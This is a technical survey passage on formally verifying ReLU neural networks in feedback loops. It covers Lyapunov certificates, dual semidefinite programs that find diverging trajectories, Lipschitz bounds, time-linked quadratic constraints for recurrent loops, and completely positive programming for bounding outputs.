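In two dimensions, the number of boundary regions is about 1.5 per unit at every size tested. In six dimensions, a network with less than a sixth as many units has 38 times as many boundary regions. Finding them takes over five hours, or 94 per cent of the total time for this certificate, so checking within the regions is not the bottleneck. Depth has a smaller and less regular effect than dimension. In two dimensions, splitting 64 units from one layer into two layers of 32 reduces the number of regions from 98 to 80. In four dimensions, splitting 48 units from one layer into two increases it from 8,762 to 11,522.

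Verifying a Lyapunov function V requires checking more regions than verifying a barrier certificate, because V must decrease everywhere and not just on a boundary. *Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) enumerates all regions of a one-layer ReLU network V within a bounded domain. V is affine on each region, so its smallest value there occurs at a vertex, and checking the vertices shows whether V is positive away from the origin. The gradient of V is constant on each region, so only the plant's dynamics vary there. To check that V decreases, the method therefore maximises the gradient times the velocity over each region separately. The optimiser is guaranteed to find the true maximum only in the limit of ever denser sampling.

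Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in a later paper also titled *Hyperlyve*, replace the optimiser with a branch-and-bound search that makes the test exact, and extend the method to deep networks. Each region of one layer can be subdivided by the next layer independently of the others, so they process the regions in parallel. They report enumerating regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools. In a two-state example, eight units divide the domain into 16 regions, as many as eight lines through one point would make. Eight lines in general position could make 37. The candidate V fails in ten of the 16 regions, and they use a counterexample from each of those ten to train it further.

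The proof assumes a continuously differentiable closed loop, which a ReLU controller generally does not produce. Handling such a controller would require enumerating its regions as well and overlaying them on those of V.

A search for V can also increase the number of regions as it proceeds. Samanipour and Poonawala add ReLU units to V to subdivide regions where V fails to decrease. But a new unit can also change V in other regions, so adding units does not guarantee progress, as *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* points out.

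Even with faster enumeration, the running time still depends on dimension. With six states, the number of cones grows roughly like n⁵, so at a fixed time per region a 150-fold speed-up allows less than three times as many units. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a piecewise-affine neural Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, which puts it in the same class as checking whether a matrix is copositive.

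## Five-unit loops and the dual program that separates instability from a loose test

When a solver finds no P and M, the loop may be unstable or the test may be too weak. Simulation can resolve this only if someone tries a starting state from which the loop fails to converge. Another common check compares the largest certified feedback gain with the Nyquist gain, which is the gain up to which the loop stays stable when the ReLU is replaced by w = v. Richardson, Turner and Gunn make this comparison for twelve loops in *Analysis of Lurie Systems with Magnitude Nonlinearities and Connections to Neural Network*. In the largest, with 100 states and 100 units, the best test certifies stability up to a gain of 2.34, against a Nyquist gain of 2.75. This gap doesn't show whether the ReLU loop is stable at gains between the two values. The ReLU and linear loops can differ in stability, as the six-unit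 network was certifiably stable at (1.0, 1.4), where the linear loop diverges.

Nishinaka and colleagues use the dual program instead. It has a solution exactly when the stability test has none, and sometimes that solution contains a starting state from which the loop does not converge.

### The two programs

They work in continuous time, with the loop

ẋ = Ax + B₁w, v = C₁x + D₁₁w, w = ReLU(v),

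where A is stable on its own and the largest singular value of D₁₁ is below one. Let F = [−C₁, I − D₁₁; 0, I], which turns (x, w) into r = [w − v; w]. Since V = xᵀPx changes at the rate 2xᵀP(Ax + B₁w), the primal program looks for a positive definite P, an entrywise nonnegative N and a diagonal J such that

L = [PA + AᵀP, PB₁; B₁ᵀP, 0] + Fᵀ(N + [0, J; J, 0])F

is negative definite. This is the reduced set with its nonnegative relaxation.

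The dual program looks for a nonzero positive semidefinite matrix H = [H₁₁, H₁₂; H₁₂ᵀ, H₂₂], with one row for each state and each unit, that meets three conditions:

1. AH₁₁ + B₁H₁₂ᵀ plus its transpose is positive semidefinite.
2. Every entry of FHFᵀ is nonnegative.
3. The entries of FHFᵀ that link wᵢ − vᵢ with wᵢ are zero.

H plays the part of the product [x; w][x; w]ᵀ, and FHFᵀ that of rrᵀ.

The two programs cannot both have solutions. If L is negative definite and H is positive semidefinite and nonzero, the trace of LH is negative. But that trace is also the sum of a term with P, which is nonnegative by condition 1, a term with N, which is nonnegative by condition 2, and a term with J, which is zero by condition 3, so it cannot be negative. A separation theorem for convex sets shows that one of the two programs always has a solution.

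### From a rank-one H to a starting state

Suppose H has rank one, so H = hhᵀ with h = (x₀, w₀). By Condition 2, no two entries of r = Fh have opposite signs, and replacing h by −h if necessary makes them all nonnegative. Condition 3 gives wᵢ(wᵢ − vᵢ) = 0 for each unit. Together, the nonnegativity and these equations define the ReLU, so w₀ is the true output of the units when the state is x₀. The state x₀ is not zero, because if it were, w₀ = ReLU(D₁₁w₀) would force w₀ to be zero too.

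Let y = Ax₀ + B₁w₀, the velocity at x₀. By condition 1, the matrix yx₀ᵀ + x₀yᵀ is positive semidefinite. If z is orthogonal to x₀, the quadratic form at z is 2(yᵀz)(x₀ᵀz) = 0. A positive semidefinite matrix maps any vector where its quadratic form is zero to the zero vector, so x₀(yᵀz) = 0 and y is orthogonal to z. Since this holds for every such z, y = λx₀ for some λ. The trace of the matrix is 2λ|x₀|², so λ ≥ 0.

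At x₀, then, the state moves straight away from the origin or not at all. Without biases, multiplying the state by a positive number multiplies the velocity by the same number, so

x(t) = e^(λt) x₀

is a trajectory. It diverges if λ > 0 and stands still if λ = 0, and in neither case is the loop stable. Nishinaka and colleagues also prove the converse: every trajectory of this form satisfies the algebraic conditions behind the dual, so it yields a rank-one H.

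### Why no smaller region is safe

The same scaling makes local and global stability equivalent, as noted in the first section. The units' inputs v solve v − D₁₁ReLU(v) = C₁x, which has exactly one solution for each x. If v solves it for x, then αv solves it for αx, for every α > 0. Multiplying the state by α therefore multiplies the velocity by α, so αx(t) is a trajectory whenever x(t) is.

Suppose that every trajectory starting within some distance δ of the origin converges to it. Any starting state x(0) can be scaled by a small enough α > 0 to lie within δ of the origin. The scaled trajectory αx(t) then converges to zero, so x(t) does too. The other requirement, that trajectories starting near the origin stay near it, is the same for local and global asymptotic stability, so the local property implies the global one. A rank-one H therefore rules out both, because every neighbourhood of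 the origin contains a starting state αx₀ whose trajectory fails to converge.

Richardson and colleagues reach the same conclusion for loops built from |v|, which include ReLU loops because ReLU(v) = (v + |v|)/2. They call it "futile" to try a local analysis after a global one fails. Their theorem assumes that the origin is the only equilibrium, but this follows from local attraction, because if x₀ were a second equilibrium, every positive multiple αx₀ would be one too, including some arbitrarily close to the origin. *Strengthened Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Lurie Systems Involving ReLU Neural Networks* gives the discrete-time counterpart.

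### Four loops with two states and five units

In the first example of Nishinaka and colleagues, the primal program finds a certificate but the Zames–Falb test fails. The norm condition on D₁₁ does not hold there, since the third row alone has length 1.71. The loop is still well defined because all 31 principal minors of I − D₁₁ are positive, which guarantees a unique v for every state.

The other three loops are unstable, and the dual finds a ray along which the state grows:

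| D₁₁ | Starting state x₀ | Units on | Growth rate λ | A starting state that converges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | (−0.6282, −0.7780) | 2 | 0.1037 | (1, 1) |
| nonzero | (0.6119, 0.7909) | 5 | 0.0807 | (−1, −1) |
| nonzero | (−0.1831, 0.9831) | 2 and 5 | 0.4858 | (1, −0.2) |

In each case a simulation from the state in the last column would have suggested stability.

The answer is easy to check without trusting the solver. With only unit 2 on, the first loop in the table is linear, with matrix

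[−1.249, 1.092; −0.160, 0.233].

Its eigenvalues are 0.104 and −1.120, and x₀ is the eigenvector for the positive one, so a state starting at x₀ doubles about every 6.7 time units. Because the other eigenvalue is negative, trajectories that start close to this ray approach its direction and also diverge.

This check also suggests a simpler method for small networks. For each activation pattern, the method computes the eigenvectors of the corresponding linear loop and tests whether one with a real, nonnegative eigenvalue produces that pattern. Five units have 32 patterns, so solving 32 eigenvalue problems of size two finds every such ray. The dual program would be more useful for networks with too many patterns to list, but the published examples include no such networks.

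### When H has higher rank

For the last loop in the table, the basic dual returned an H with rank above one. A rank-one solution also existed, because the ray exists, but the solver found a different one. Interior-point methods tend to return higher-rank solutions because they approach the middle of the solution set, where the rank is highest. Nishinaka and colleagues try to lower the rank with a common heuristic, minimising the trace of H while fixing the trace of its state block at one.

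A hierarchy of larger programs also shrinks the solution set. At order N, the unknown matrix stands in for the product of the stacked vector (h, λh, …, λᴺ⁻¹h) with its transpose. It has 2N − 1 different blocks, ℋ₀ to ℋ_{2N−2}, and the block in row i and column j depends only on i + j. Each block must satisfy conditions 2 and 3, and [A B₁]ℋᵢ must equal the state rows of ℋᵢ₊₁, which expresses Ax₀ + B₁w₀ = λx₀. For the last loop, order 2 still gave no rank-one solution, but order 3 did.

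With d states and n units, the matrix at order N has N(d + n) rows, or 21 for this loop at order 3. Lasserre's general hierarchy for polynomial problems would need 165 rows at the same order, because it includes every monomial up to degree three. However, the convergence theory for Lasserre's hierarchy doesn't cover the smaller programs, and Nishinaka and colleagues have not proved that whenever a ray exists, some order will expose it.

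A solution of higher rank gives no verdict, because stable loops have such solutions too. Consider a damped mass on a spring that is four times as stiff on one side as on the other:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂ − 3 ReLU(x₁).

The energy ½x₁² + ½x₂² + 1.5 ReLU(x₁)² falls at the rate x₂², so the mass comes to rest at the origin from every start. But no quadratic V proves it. At a = (1, −2) the velocity is b = (−2, −2), and at b it is −2a. V therefore changes at the rate 2aᵀPb at the first point and −4aᵀPb at the second, and these cannot both be negative. The dual has the solution

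H = 2hhᵀ + kkᵀ, with h = (1, −2, 1) and k = (−2, −2, 0),

which has rank two. It combines two genuine points of the loop, neither of which lies on a ray that escapes.

An unstable loop may also have no rank-one solution. Take the plant ẋ = −x + u with two states, and let four units with inputs x₁, −x₁, x₂ and −x₂ produce a linear controller such that

ẋ₁ = 0.1x₁ − x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ + 0.1x₂.

Every trajectory except the origin spirals outwards, so none escapes along a ray. The basic dual has a solution, as it must for an unstable loop, but the duals of order 2 and above have none. Conditions 2 and 3 force w₁ − w₂ = x₁ and w₃ − w₄ = x₂ in each block, so the state part X₁ of ℋ₁ equals [0.1, −1; 1, 0.1]X₀, where X₀ is the state part of ℋ₀. X₁ must be symmetric, which requires the trace of X₀ to be zero, and the whole solution is then zero. The lack of a dual solution therefore proves stability only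 at order 1. At higher orders it proves that no escaping ray exists, but the loop may still diverge by spiralling outwards.

### Other nonlinearities and discrete time

A rank-one solution answers the question only for the class of functions that the multipliers describe. *On Dual of LMIs for Absolute Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Feedback Systems* (Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues, 2024) takes the dual of the Zames–Falb test. A rank-one solution of this dual yields a function with slopes between 0 and 1 and a nonzero equilibrium of the loop that contains it. In the paper's example, which has two states and four units, the state (0.7321, 1.5697) is such an equilibrium. The constructed function outputs 0.0111 for the input 0.7985, where a ReLU would output 0.7985. Stability therefore fails for at least one function in the class, but the loop might still be stable with ReLUs.

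In discrete time, even the ReLU version needs an additional condition. The first condition becomes x₊x₊ᵀ − x₀x₀ᵀ ⪰ 0 (positive semidefinite), where x₊ is the next state. This requires x₊ = μx₀ with |μ| ≥ 1, but allows μ to be negative. The first section's loop x(k+1) = −2x(k) + 2.1 ReLU(x(k)) is stable, yet it moves from −1 to 2 and so has the rank-one solution with h = (−1, 0). After the sign change, the unit switches on and the state shrinks. If we also require μ > 0, the activation pattern repeats and the argument for instability holds. In *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems*, Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues (2025) look for destabilising slope-restricted functions in discrete time, again with Zames–Falb multipliers.

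### How far a network's output can move

For feedforward networks, the same idea can show that a computed bound is exact. Let f(x) = W₁ ReLU(W₀x + b₀) + b₁, and fix an input x̄ and a radius ε. Ebihara and colleagues bound the largest value of |f(x) − f(x̄)| over all x within ε of x̄. They call this maximum the local Lipschitz constant, although it is a distance rather than a ratio of distances.

Biases make the problem inhomogeneous, so the copositive multiplier gets one more row. Its vector is now s = [1; w − v; w], and Q has size 2n + 1. The constant entry lets the solver use wᵢ ≥ 0 and wᵢ − vᵢ ≥ 0 directly, as linear terms. The program minimises ℓ² subject to

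|W₁w + b₁ − f(x̄)|² − ℓ² + τ(ε² − |x − x̄|²) + sᵀQs + 2(w − v)ᵀJw ≤ 0

for all x and w, with v = W₀x + b₀, τ ≥ 0, J diagonal and Q entrywise nonnegative. For a true input within the radius, the terms with τ and Q are nonnegative and the term with J is zero, so the output cannot move further than ℓ.

The dual maximises the squared change in the output over positive semidefinite matrices H that relax the product of the vector (1, x, w) and its transpose. Its optimal value equals the primal's. If the optimal H has rank one, the conditions again force w to be the true ReLU output, and H contains an input x*, within the radius, at which the output changes by exactly ℓ, so the upper bound is exact. Ebihara and colleagues note that this conclusion does not hold for the duals of the Zames–Falb or LipSDP multipliers.

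A higher rank is less harmful here than in the stability problem because the upper bound remains valid. The entries of H that link 1 with x still give an input within the radius. Evaluating the network at that input gives a lower bound, so the true value lies between the two bounds.

| | Random network | Classifier of handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, units, outputs | 3, 6, 3 | 784, 500, 10 |
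| Units in the program | 6 | 26 |
| Radius ε | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Upper bound | 0.1088 | 0.1416 |
| Movement at the extracted input | 0.1088 | 0.1416 |
| Time | 0.053 s | 2,289 s |

Both solutions had rank one. The first example has six units, but only units 4 and 6 can switch within the radius, so it is easier than a problem in which all six can switch.

The third section reduces the classifier from 500 units to 26 by bounding each unit's input. Over the ball, the input to unit i lies between v̄ᵢ − ε|cᵢ| and v̄ᵢ + ε|cᵢ|, where v̄ᵢ is its input at x̄ and cᵢ is its row of W₀. If this interval does not cross zero, the unit is linear throughout the ball. Removing these units shrinks the multiplier from size 1,001 to 53.

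A second exact reduction would lower the input dimension. The reduced network's output depends on x only through the inputs to its 26 units and a linear term with ten outputs, so at most 36 directions in the 784-dimensional pixel space matter. Restricting x − x̄ to these directions leaves the bound unchanged and would shrink the matrix inequality from 811 rows to 63. This should remove most of the 38 minutes.

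The chosen image shows a 2. Its score is 0.7448 and the next highest is 0.5347. If the output moves by ℓ, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2ℓ, so no other digit can score higher while ℓ is below (0.7448 − 0.5347)/√2 = 0.1485. The bound of 0.1416 on ℓ therefore proves that every image within the radius is still classified as a 2, though the radius is small, about one per cent of the length of the image vector. Any upper bound below 0.1485 would have proved this, so the bound did not need to be exact. If the bound had exceeded 0.1485, its exactness would have ruled out a loose relaxation as the cause, but the classification might still have been safe, because the largest movement of the output need not change the digit.

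*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the rank condition geometrically, following work by R. Y. Zhang from 2020. It represents each unknown and the constant 1 by a vector, and the matrix entries are the inner products of these vectors. The relaxation is tight if some optimal solution has all these vectors on one line.

No efficient program can be exact for every network unless P = NP. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) reduces MAX-2SAT, the problem of satisfying as many two-variable logical clauses as possible, to computing the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one input. It is NP-hard to compute such constants exactly or to approximate them to within arbitrarily small relative error. These networks need several hidden layers, because a network with one input and a single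 hidden layer of n units has at most n + 1 linear pieces, which are easy to list.

Newer methods for larger networks avoid solving the full program. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) splits each unit's input into its positive and negative parts and relaxes the condition that their product is zero. Every nonnegative value of one dual variable then gives a valid linear lower bound on a weighted sum of the unit outputs, so the search can stop early, whereas the rank test needs an optimal dual solution. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) extends such bounds to inputs that are linear images of an ellipsoid. Its full dual requires a dense matrix to be positive semidefinite, and enforcing that takes too much computation.

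## Recurrent networks tested over several time steps

A recurrent network applies the same ReLU units at every step, so values from different steps obey joint inequalities. For example, ReLU outputs are nonnegative, so w(k)w(k−1) ≥ 0 holds for one unit at two successive steps, just as w₁w₂ ≥ 0 holds for two units at one step. Most constraints in the earlier sections relate values at a single step. Adding constraints on products across steps can certify much more, even for a loop with one unit.

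### A loop that no single-instant test can settle

Vahedi Noori and colleagues took a standard test case for Zames–Falb multipliers, with two states, one unit and a feedback gain α ≥ 0. The unit's input follows

v(k+2) = 0.5 v(k+1) − α(2w(k+1) + 0.92w(k)).

If w = v, this loop is linear and loses stability at α = 1/0.92 ≈ 1.087. With a ReLU, it is stable at every gain. Suppose α ≥ 1/4. If v(k+1) is positive, then v(k+2) ≤ (0.5 − 2α)v(k+1) ≤ 0. If v(k+1) is zero or negative, v(k+2) is too. The ReLU therefore outputs zero from the third step at the latest, and its input soon halves at every step. Vahedi Noori and colleagues simulated the loop at α = 100 from 20 random starting states, and every run converged.

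The single-instant test nevertheless stops at α ≈ 0.651 because of two separate obstacles. With α = 1, v(0) = 1 and w(−1) = 0, the next values are w(0) = 1, v(1) = −1.5, w(1) = 0 and v(2) = −1.67. The state consists of v(k) and w(k−1), so after two steps it is −1.67 times its initial value. A quadratic V takes the same value at x and −x, so it has grown by a factor of 1.67² ≈ 2.8.

A proof above 0.651 needs both a richer V that can handle the true trajectory and constraints that exclude a false one. For one unit, the valid constraints at a single instant all allow w to be either 0 or v, whatever the sign of v. They therefore allow w(2) = −1.67, after which the same two steps can repeat forever with growing values, and no V can decrease along that sequence. A constraint across time rules the sequence out because w(2)(w(1) − v(1)) would equal −1.67 × 1.5 ≈ −2.5, and this product is never negative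 for a ReLU.

### Stacking

The 2024 method treats T steps as one block. Substituting the plant equation into itself gives the state at the end of the block as a linear function of the state at the start and all unit outputs in between. The number of states stays the same, but the n units become nT. V only has to be smaller at the end of the block than at the start. The multiplier may use nonnegative products of any two entries in the block.

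For the one-unit loop, the best possible result of this method can be calculated. From the starting state above, with α > 1/4 and T ≥ 2, the state after T steps is (0.25 − 1.92α)/2^(T−2) times the starting state. A quadratic V can decrease only if this factor is below one in size, so

α < (2^(T−2) + 0.25)/1.92.

| Steps T in a block | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any quadratic V | 0.651 | 1.172 | 2.214 | 4.297 | 33.46 |
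| Largest α certified | 0.652 | 1.173 | 2.216 | 4.300 | 33.47 |

The certified values exceed the limit only by amounts within the search tolerance. The nonnegative products already reach the limit, so the complete set, with its 2ᵀ copositivity conditions, could not improve any of these results. At T = 12 the formula allows 533, but the search had a ceiling of 200 and ended at 181.5, possibly for numerical reasons. Each search took about five seconds, and this changed little as T grew.

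### A filter that stores the last N steps

Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, replaced the blocks with a sliding window. A filter stores the last N inputs and outputs, starting from zeros, and produces

z(k) = [v(k); …; v(k−N); w(k); …; w(k−N)].

The constraint now applies to a running total:

Σ z(k)ᵀ M z(k) ≥ 0, summed from k = 0 to t, for every t ≥ 0.

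Control theorists call this a hard integral quadratic constraint, where "hard" means that it holds at every finite t. The combined state x̂ of the plant and filter contains x and the stored values, and V becomes x̂ᵀPx̂. The matrix inequality has the same form as before, and the state again converges to zero by the summation argument from the first section.

V can now depend on the recent past, which removes the first obstacle. V no longer has to treat two states x alike just because they are multiples of each other, since their histories may differ.

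For a general function with slopes between 0 and 1 that passes through the origin, the time-linked constraints are the dynamic version of the Zames–Falb family. With one unit, they use weights mᵢ for i from −N to N, where mᵢ multiplies w at one time and v − w at a time i steps earlier. All weights except m₀ must be at most zero, and their total must be at least zero. Taking m₀ = 1 and m₁ = −1 gives

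Σ w(k)[(v(k) − w(k)) − (v(k−1) − w(k−1))] ≥ 0.

Individual terms of this sum can be negative, but a rearrangement inequality guarantees that the running total is nonnegative. The condition on the sum of the weights keeps m₀ large enough for that argument.

The ReLU needs no such compensation because each time-linked product is valid on its own. As with the single-instant constraints, the condition on the total no longer applies, and m₀ may have either sign. Products of the form w(k)w(k−i) and (w(k) − v(k))(w(k−i) − v(k−i)) can also be added with nonnegative weights.

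In March 2026, Vahedi Noori and colleagues extended this to n repeated units, where each weight becomes an n × n matrix Qᵢ. For general slope-restricted functions, every entry of the Qᵢ except those on the diagonal of Q₀ must be at most zero, and the sum of all the Qᵢ must have nonnegative row and column sums. For ReLUs, only the sign conditions remain, so the diagonal of Q₀ is unconstrained. The ReLU family contains the slope-restricted one, so a ReLU test with the same N is never weaker in theory.

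The ReLU constraint also holds at every instant, without any summation. A window of N + 1 steps contains n(N + 1) ReLU values, and M is a valid single-instant multiplier for n(N + 1) units.

### One unit, four kinds of constraint

For the one-unit loop, the largest certified gains are:

| Time steps linked | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, filter | 0.6504 | 1.4553 | 169.68 | 221.19 |
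| ReLU, stacking | 0.6516 | 0.6516 | 1.1734 | 2.2156 |
| Slope-restricted, filter | 0.6500 | 0.9094 | 0.9109 | 0.9109 |
| Slope-restricted, stacking | 0.6516 | 0.6516 | 0.8072 | 0.8484 |

With three linked steps, the filter certifies a gain about 145 times as large as stacking does. The loop is stable at every gain, so the limits of 169.68 and 221.19 come from the test or from the solver's accuracy.

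The value of 0.911 for slope-restricted functions, however, is essentially exact. If the ReLU is replaced by f(v) = max(v, −1), whose slopes are 0 and 1, the loop can repeat the inputs 2.16, −2.02 and −1 forever at α ≈ 0.9115. For any larger α, the function max(sv, −1) with s = 0.9115/α produces the same kind of oscillation, so no valid test for the whole class can certify values of α above 0.9115.

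The 2024 paper quotes 1.087 as a gain that Zames–Falb multipliers certify for all slope-restricted functions, but the oscillation contradicts this. The figure probably refers to odd functions, those with f(−v) = −f(v), for which *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* (2018) allows weights mᵢ of either sign. A bound for odd functions would not cover max(v, −1), which is not odd.

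### Two units with a disturbance

The 2026 paper bounds the ℓ2 gain of a network with four states and two ReLU units. Each unit has its own disturbance added to its input, and e is the output of the first unit. Solver times, averaged over ten runs, are in brackets.

| | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, filter | 4.017 (0.46 s) | 1.554 (0.62 s) | 1.300 (0.90 s) | 1.136 (1.34 s) |
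| ReLU, N+1 stacked steps | 4.017 (0.41 s) | 3.761 (0.36 s) | 3.410 (0.57 s) | 2.357 (0.79 s) |
| Slope-restricted, filter | 14.22 (0.39 s) | 1.787 (0.40 s) | 1.698 (0.57 s) | 1.698 (0.76 s) |
| Slope-restricted, N+1 stacked steps | 14.22 (0.43 s) | 8.910 (0.31 s) | 6.473 (0.36 s) | 3.308 (0.50 s) |

The true gain is at least 1, because setting the first disturbance to 1 at one step and zero otherwise makes the first unit output 1 at that step. The bound of 1.136 is therefore at most 14 per cent too high, while the single-instant bound could be four times the true value.

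Memory matters more here than knowing that the function is a ReLU. With one stored step, the constraints for general slope-restricted functions give a bound of 1.787, which is tighter than the bound from the ReLU constraints over four stacked steps. But the slope-restricted bound stops improving at 1.698, while the ReLU bound keeps falling.

Storing more steps can never worsen the best bound. Vahedi Noori and colleagues take a certificate for N and extend P and M with zeros, so that the newly stored values have no effect. The larger matrix L then gains rows and columns of zeros, so it is only negative semidefinite. Adding ε times the squared length of the newly stored values to V fixes this. At the next step, the filter overwrites these values with ones that the original certificate already covers. The change in V therefore gains −ε times the squared length of the newly stored values and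 +ε times that of the values that replace them. Because the original inequality is strict, it still holds with the positive term added when ε is small.

### The number of conditions

Both methods require a lot of computation if they use every valid constraint. With nT units in a block, the complete set has 2^(nT) copositivity conditions. Four units over five steps give 1,048,576 conditions, compared with 16 at a single instant. A filter window of five steps gives the same number.

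For four units and five steps, stacking uses 780 nonnegative products. The filter needs at most 284, since it only pairs the present step with itself and with each stored one. But storing four steps adds 32 state variables. For a plant with four states, this raises the number of free entries in P from 10 to 666. Counting both products and free entries, the total is at most 950 for the filter and 790 for stacking.

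Vahedi Noori and colleagues leave using the complete set in time-linked constraints to future work in both their 2025 and 2026 papers. The resulting constraints would be valid, because any multiplier from the complete set for n(N + 1) units gives a nonnegative value in each window, so the running total is also nonnegative. One unit over four linked steps would require 16 conditions of size four, for which the semidefinite-plus-nonnegative relaxation is exact.

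A test over several time steps, like a test at a single instant, can leave out activation patterns that the loop never produces. For example, when α ≥ 1/4, the one-unit loop produces only four of the 32 possible patterns over five steps.

*L₂₊ Induced Norm Analysis of Continuous-Time LTI Systems Using Positive Filters* (2024) uses positive filters in place of stored time steps, which continuous-time systems don't have. The filters turn nonnegative signals into additional nonnegative signals, which a copositive multiplier then combines.

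### The failure of the O'Shea–Zames–Falb test

Joaquin Carrasco proposed the conjecture mentioned in the first section, that the dynamic Zames–Falb family certifies every stable loop of its kind. Su, Seiler and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers*, state it for a stable linear plant with one input and one output, in feedback with a function that is nondecreasing, bounded by a multiple of its input and the same at every step. The conjecture is that the loop is stable for all such functions, with a common bound on the gain, exactly when a suitable multiplier exists.

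In *On the exactness of a stability test for Lur'e systems*, Kharitenko and Scherer (2022) proved that when the test fails, some larger loop, made of several copies of the plant coupled through a single nonlinearity with several inputs and outputs, lacks a common gain bound. In their example, five copies are enough. They conjectured that the test is not exact for the original single loop.

Kharitenko proved this in July 2026 with the same plant, using a larger family of multipliers. After a change of variables, the function is nondecreasing. N successive inputs and the number zero can be ordered in (N+1)! ways, and the outputs must follow the same order as the inputs. Within one order, every input is a sum of nonnegative gaps between neighbours, or minus such a sum if it is negative, and the same holds for the outputs. The constraint then becomes a quadratic form in 2N nonnegative gaps, so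 M is valid for that order exactly when the form's matrix is copositive.

Reversing an order only changes the sign of all inputs and outputs, which leaves a quadratic form unchanged. Half of the conditions are therefore redundant, so 360 of the 720 for N = 5 would be enough.

The refutation needs only N = 4, where the relaxed test certifies slopes up to κ ≈ 2.078. The Zames–Falb family cannot certify slopes above about 1.84 for any N. To rule out rounding errors, Kharitenko gives a certificate for κ = 2 in exact fractions.

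The result covers discrete-time loops with one input and one output, and it requires stability for every function through the origin with slopes between 0 and κ. The function κ ReLU(v) is in this class, so the certificate also proves that the example plant is stable with a ReLU for κ up to 2.1466. At κ = 37/17 ≈ 2.176, the ReLU loop has a nonzero equilibrium and is not stable, so little remains undecided for this plant.

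The proof implies less about other ReLU loops, because the conjecture concerned a whole class of functions, and a loop can be unstable for some function in the class but stable with a ReLU. For example, the Zames–Falb test must fail for the one-unit loop when the gain α is above 0.9115, but the ReLU loop is stable at every gain. The proof also does not show that the ReLU constraints of 2025 and 2026 are conservative, since they already go beyond the Zames–Falb family.

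Kharitenko's construction also applies to ReLUs and requires less computation. For one unit over a window of five steps, it needs 32 copositivity conditions of size five, compared with 720 of size ten for general nondecreasing functions.

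## A ten-unit network verified through completely positive programming

Unlike stability, which depends on the whole loop, output limits can be checked on the controller alone. The check is whether the output stays within a limit, such as an actuator's range, for every state in a given region. It treats the network as feedforward and needs no Lyapunov function. The task is to minimize a linear function of the output over a set of inputs. A relaxation gives a lower bound on this minimum, but the bound may be too low to prove a limit that the network does satisfy.

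### Positive and negative parts

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) uses the same nonnegative quantities as the stability tests. For a unit with input v, the positive part is its output w, and the negative part is w − v. An input of 3 gives parts 3 and 0, and an input of −2 gives parts 0 and 2. As before, requiring both parts to be nonnegative and their product to be zero defines the ReLU.

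They split the network's inputs and outputs in the same way. A nonnegative slack variable s turns each limit on the input into an equation, so that x₁ ≤ 0.1 becomes x₁ + s = 0.1. With all parts and slacks collected in one vector z, the problem is to minimise cᵀz subject to

aᵢᵀz = bᵢ for every i, zⱼzₖ = 0 for each pair of parts, and z ≥ 0.

The equations contain the weights, the biases and the input limits. Only the products make the problem nonconvex, so the next step treats them as unknowns. Let X stand for zzᵀ, and require

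aᵢᵀz = bᵢ, aᵢᵀXaᵢ = bᵢ², Xⱼₖ = 0 for each pair of parts, and Z = [1, zᵀ; z, X] completely positive.

A matrix is completely positive if it equals BBᵀ for some matrix B with nonnegative entries. These matrices form a convex cone, and everything else in the problem is linear in z and X, so the new problem is convex.

It is also exact. Any permitted input gives a feasible Z, so the new minimum cannot be above the true one. For the other direction, let (ξₖ, zₖ) be the columns of B. Then Σξₖ² = 1 and Σξₖzₖ = z, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

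bᵢ² = (Σ ξₖ aᵢᵀzₖ)² ≤ (Σ ξₖ²)(Σ (aᵢᵀzₖ)²) = aᵢᵀXaᵢ = bᵢ².

Both ends are equal, which forces aᵢᵀzₖ = ξₖbᵢ in every column. Each zero entry of X is a sum of nonnegative products, so all of these products are zero. Dividing a column by its ξₖ therefore gives a vector that satisfies all the original conditions, meaning that it describes the network's true response to some permitted input. The vector z is an average of these responses with weights ξₖ², and an average cannot be below the lowest of them. (Columns with ξₖ = 0 do not affect z.)

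Brown and colleagues derive the result from a theorem that Burer proved in 2009 for a larger class of quadratic programs. The problem is still NP-hard, but all the difficulty is now in the requirement that Z be completely positive.

The Cauchy–Schwarz step does not use the signs of the entries, so it also works when Z is only positive semidefinite. Every column still satisfies the equations given by the weights and biases exactly. But its entries may be negative, and nonzero products from different columns may cancel to give a zero in X.

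### The copositive dual and the order of the bounds

If Q is copositive and Z = BBᵀ is completely positive, the trace of QZ is the sum of bₖᵀQbₖ over the columns bₖ of B, and so it is nonnegative. This makes the two cones dual to each other. To prove that γ is a lower bound, one looks for numbers αᵢ, βᵢ and μⱼ such that the quadratic form

t cᵀz − γt² + Σ αᵢ t(aᵢᵀz − bᵢt) + Σ βᵢ((aᵢᵀz)² − bᵢ²t²) + Σ μⱼ wⱼ(wⱼ − vⱼ)

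is copositive in (t, z). (The last sum also has a term for each input and output that was split.) At t = 1 and a true response of the network, all the sums vanish and cᵀz ≥ γ remains. The numbers μⱼ do the same work as the free diagonal J in the stability tests.

Brown, Bernal Neira and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Copositive Framework for Analysis of Hybrid Ising-Classical Algorithms* that, for the mixed-binary quadratic programs that Burer's theorem covers, the copositive dual has the same optimal value as the original problem. *Quantum-Classical Hybrid Methods for Optimization* (2026) points out that there may be no choice of multipliers that attains this value, in which case the bounds only approach it.

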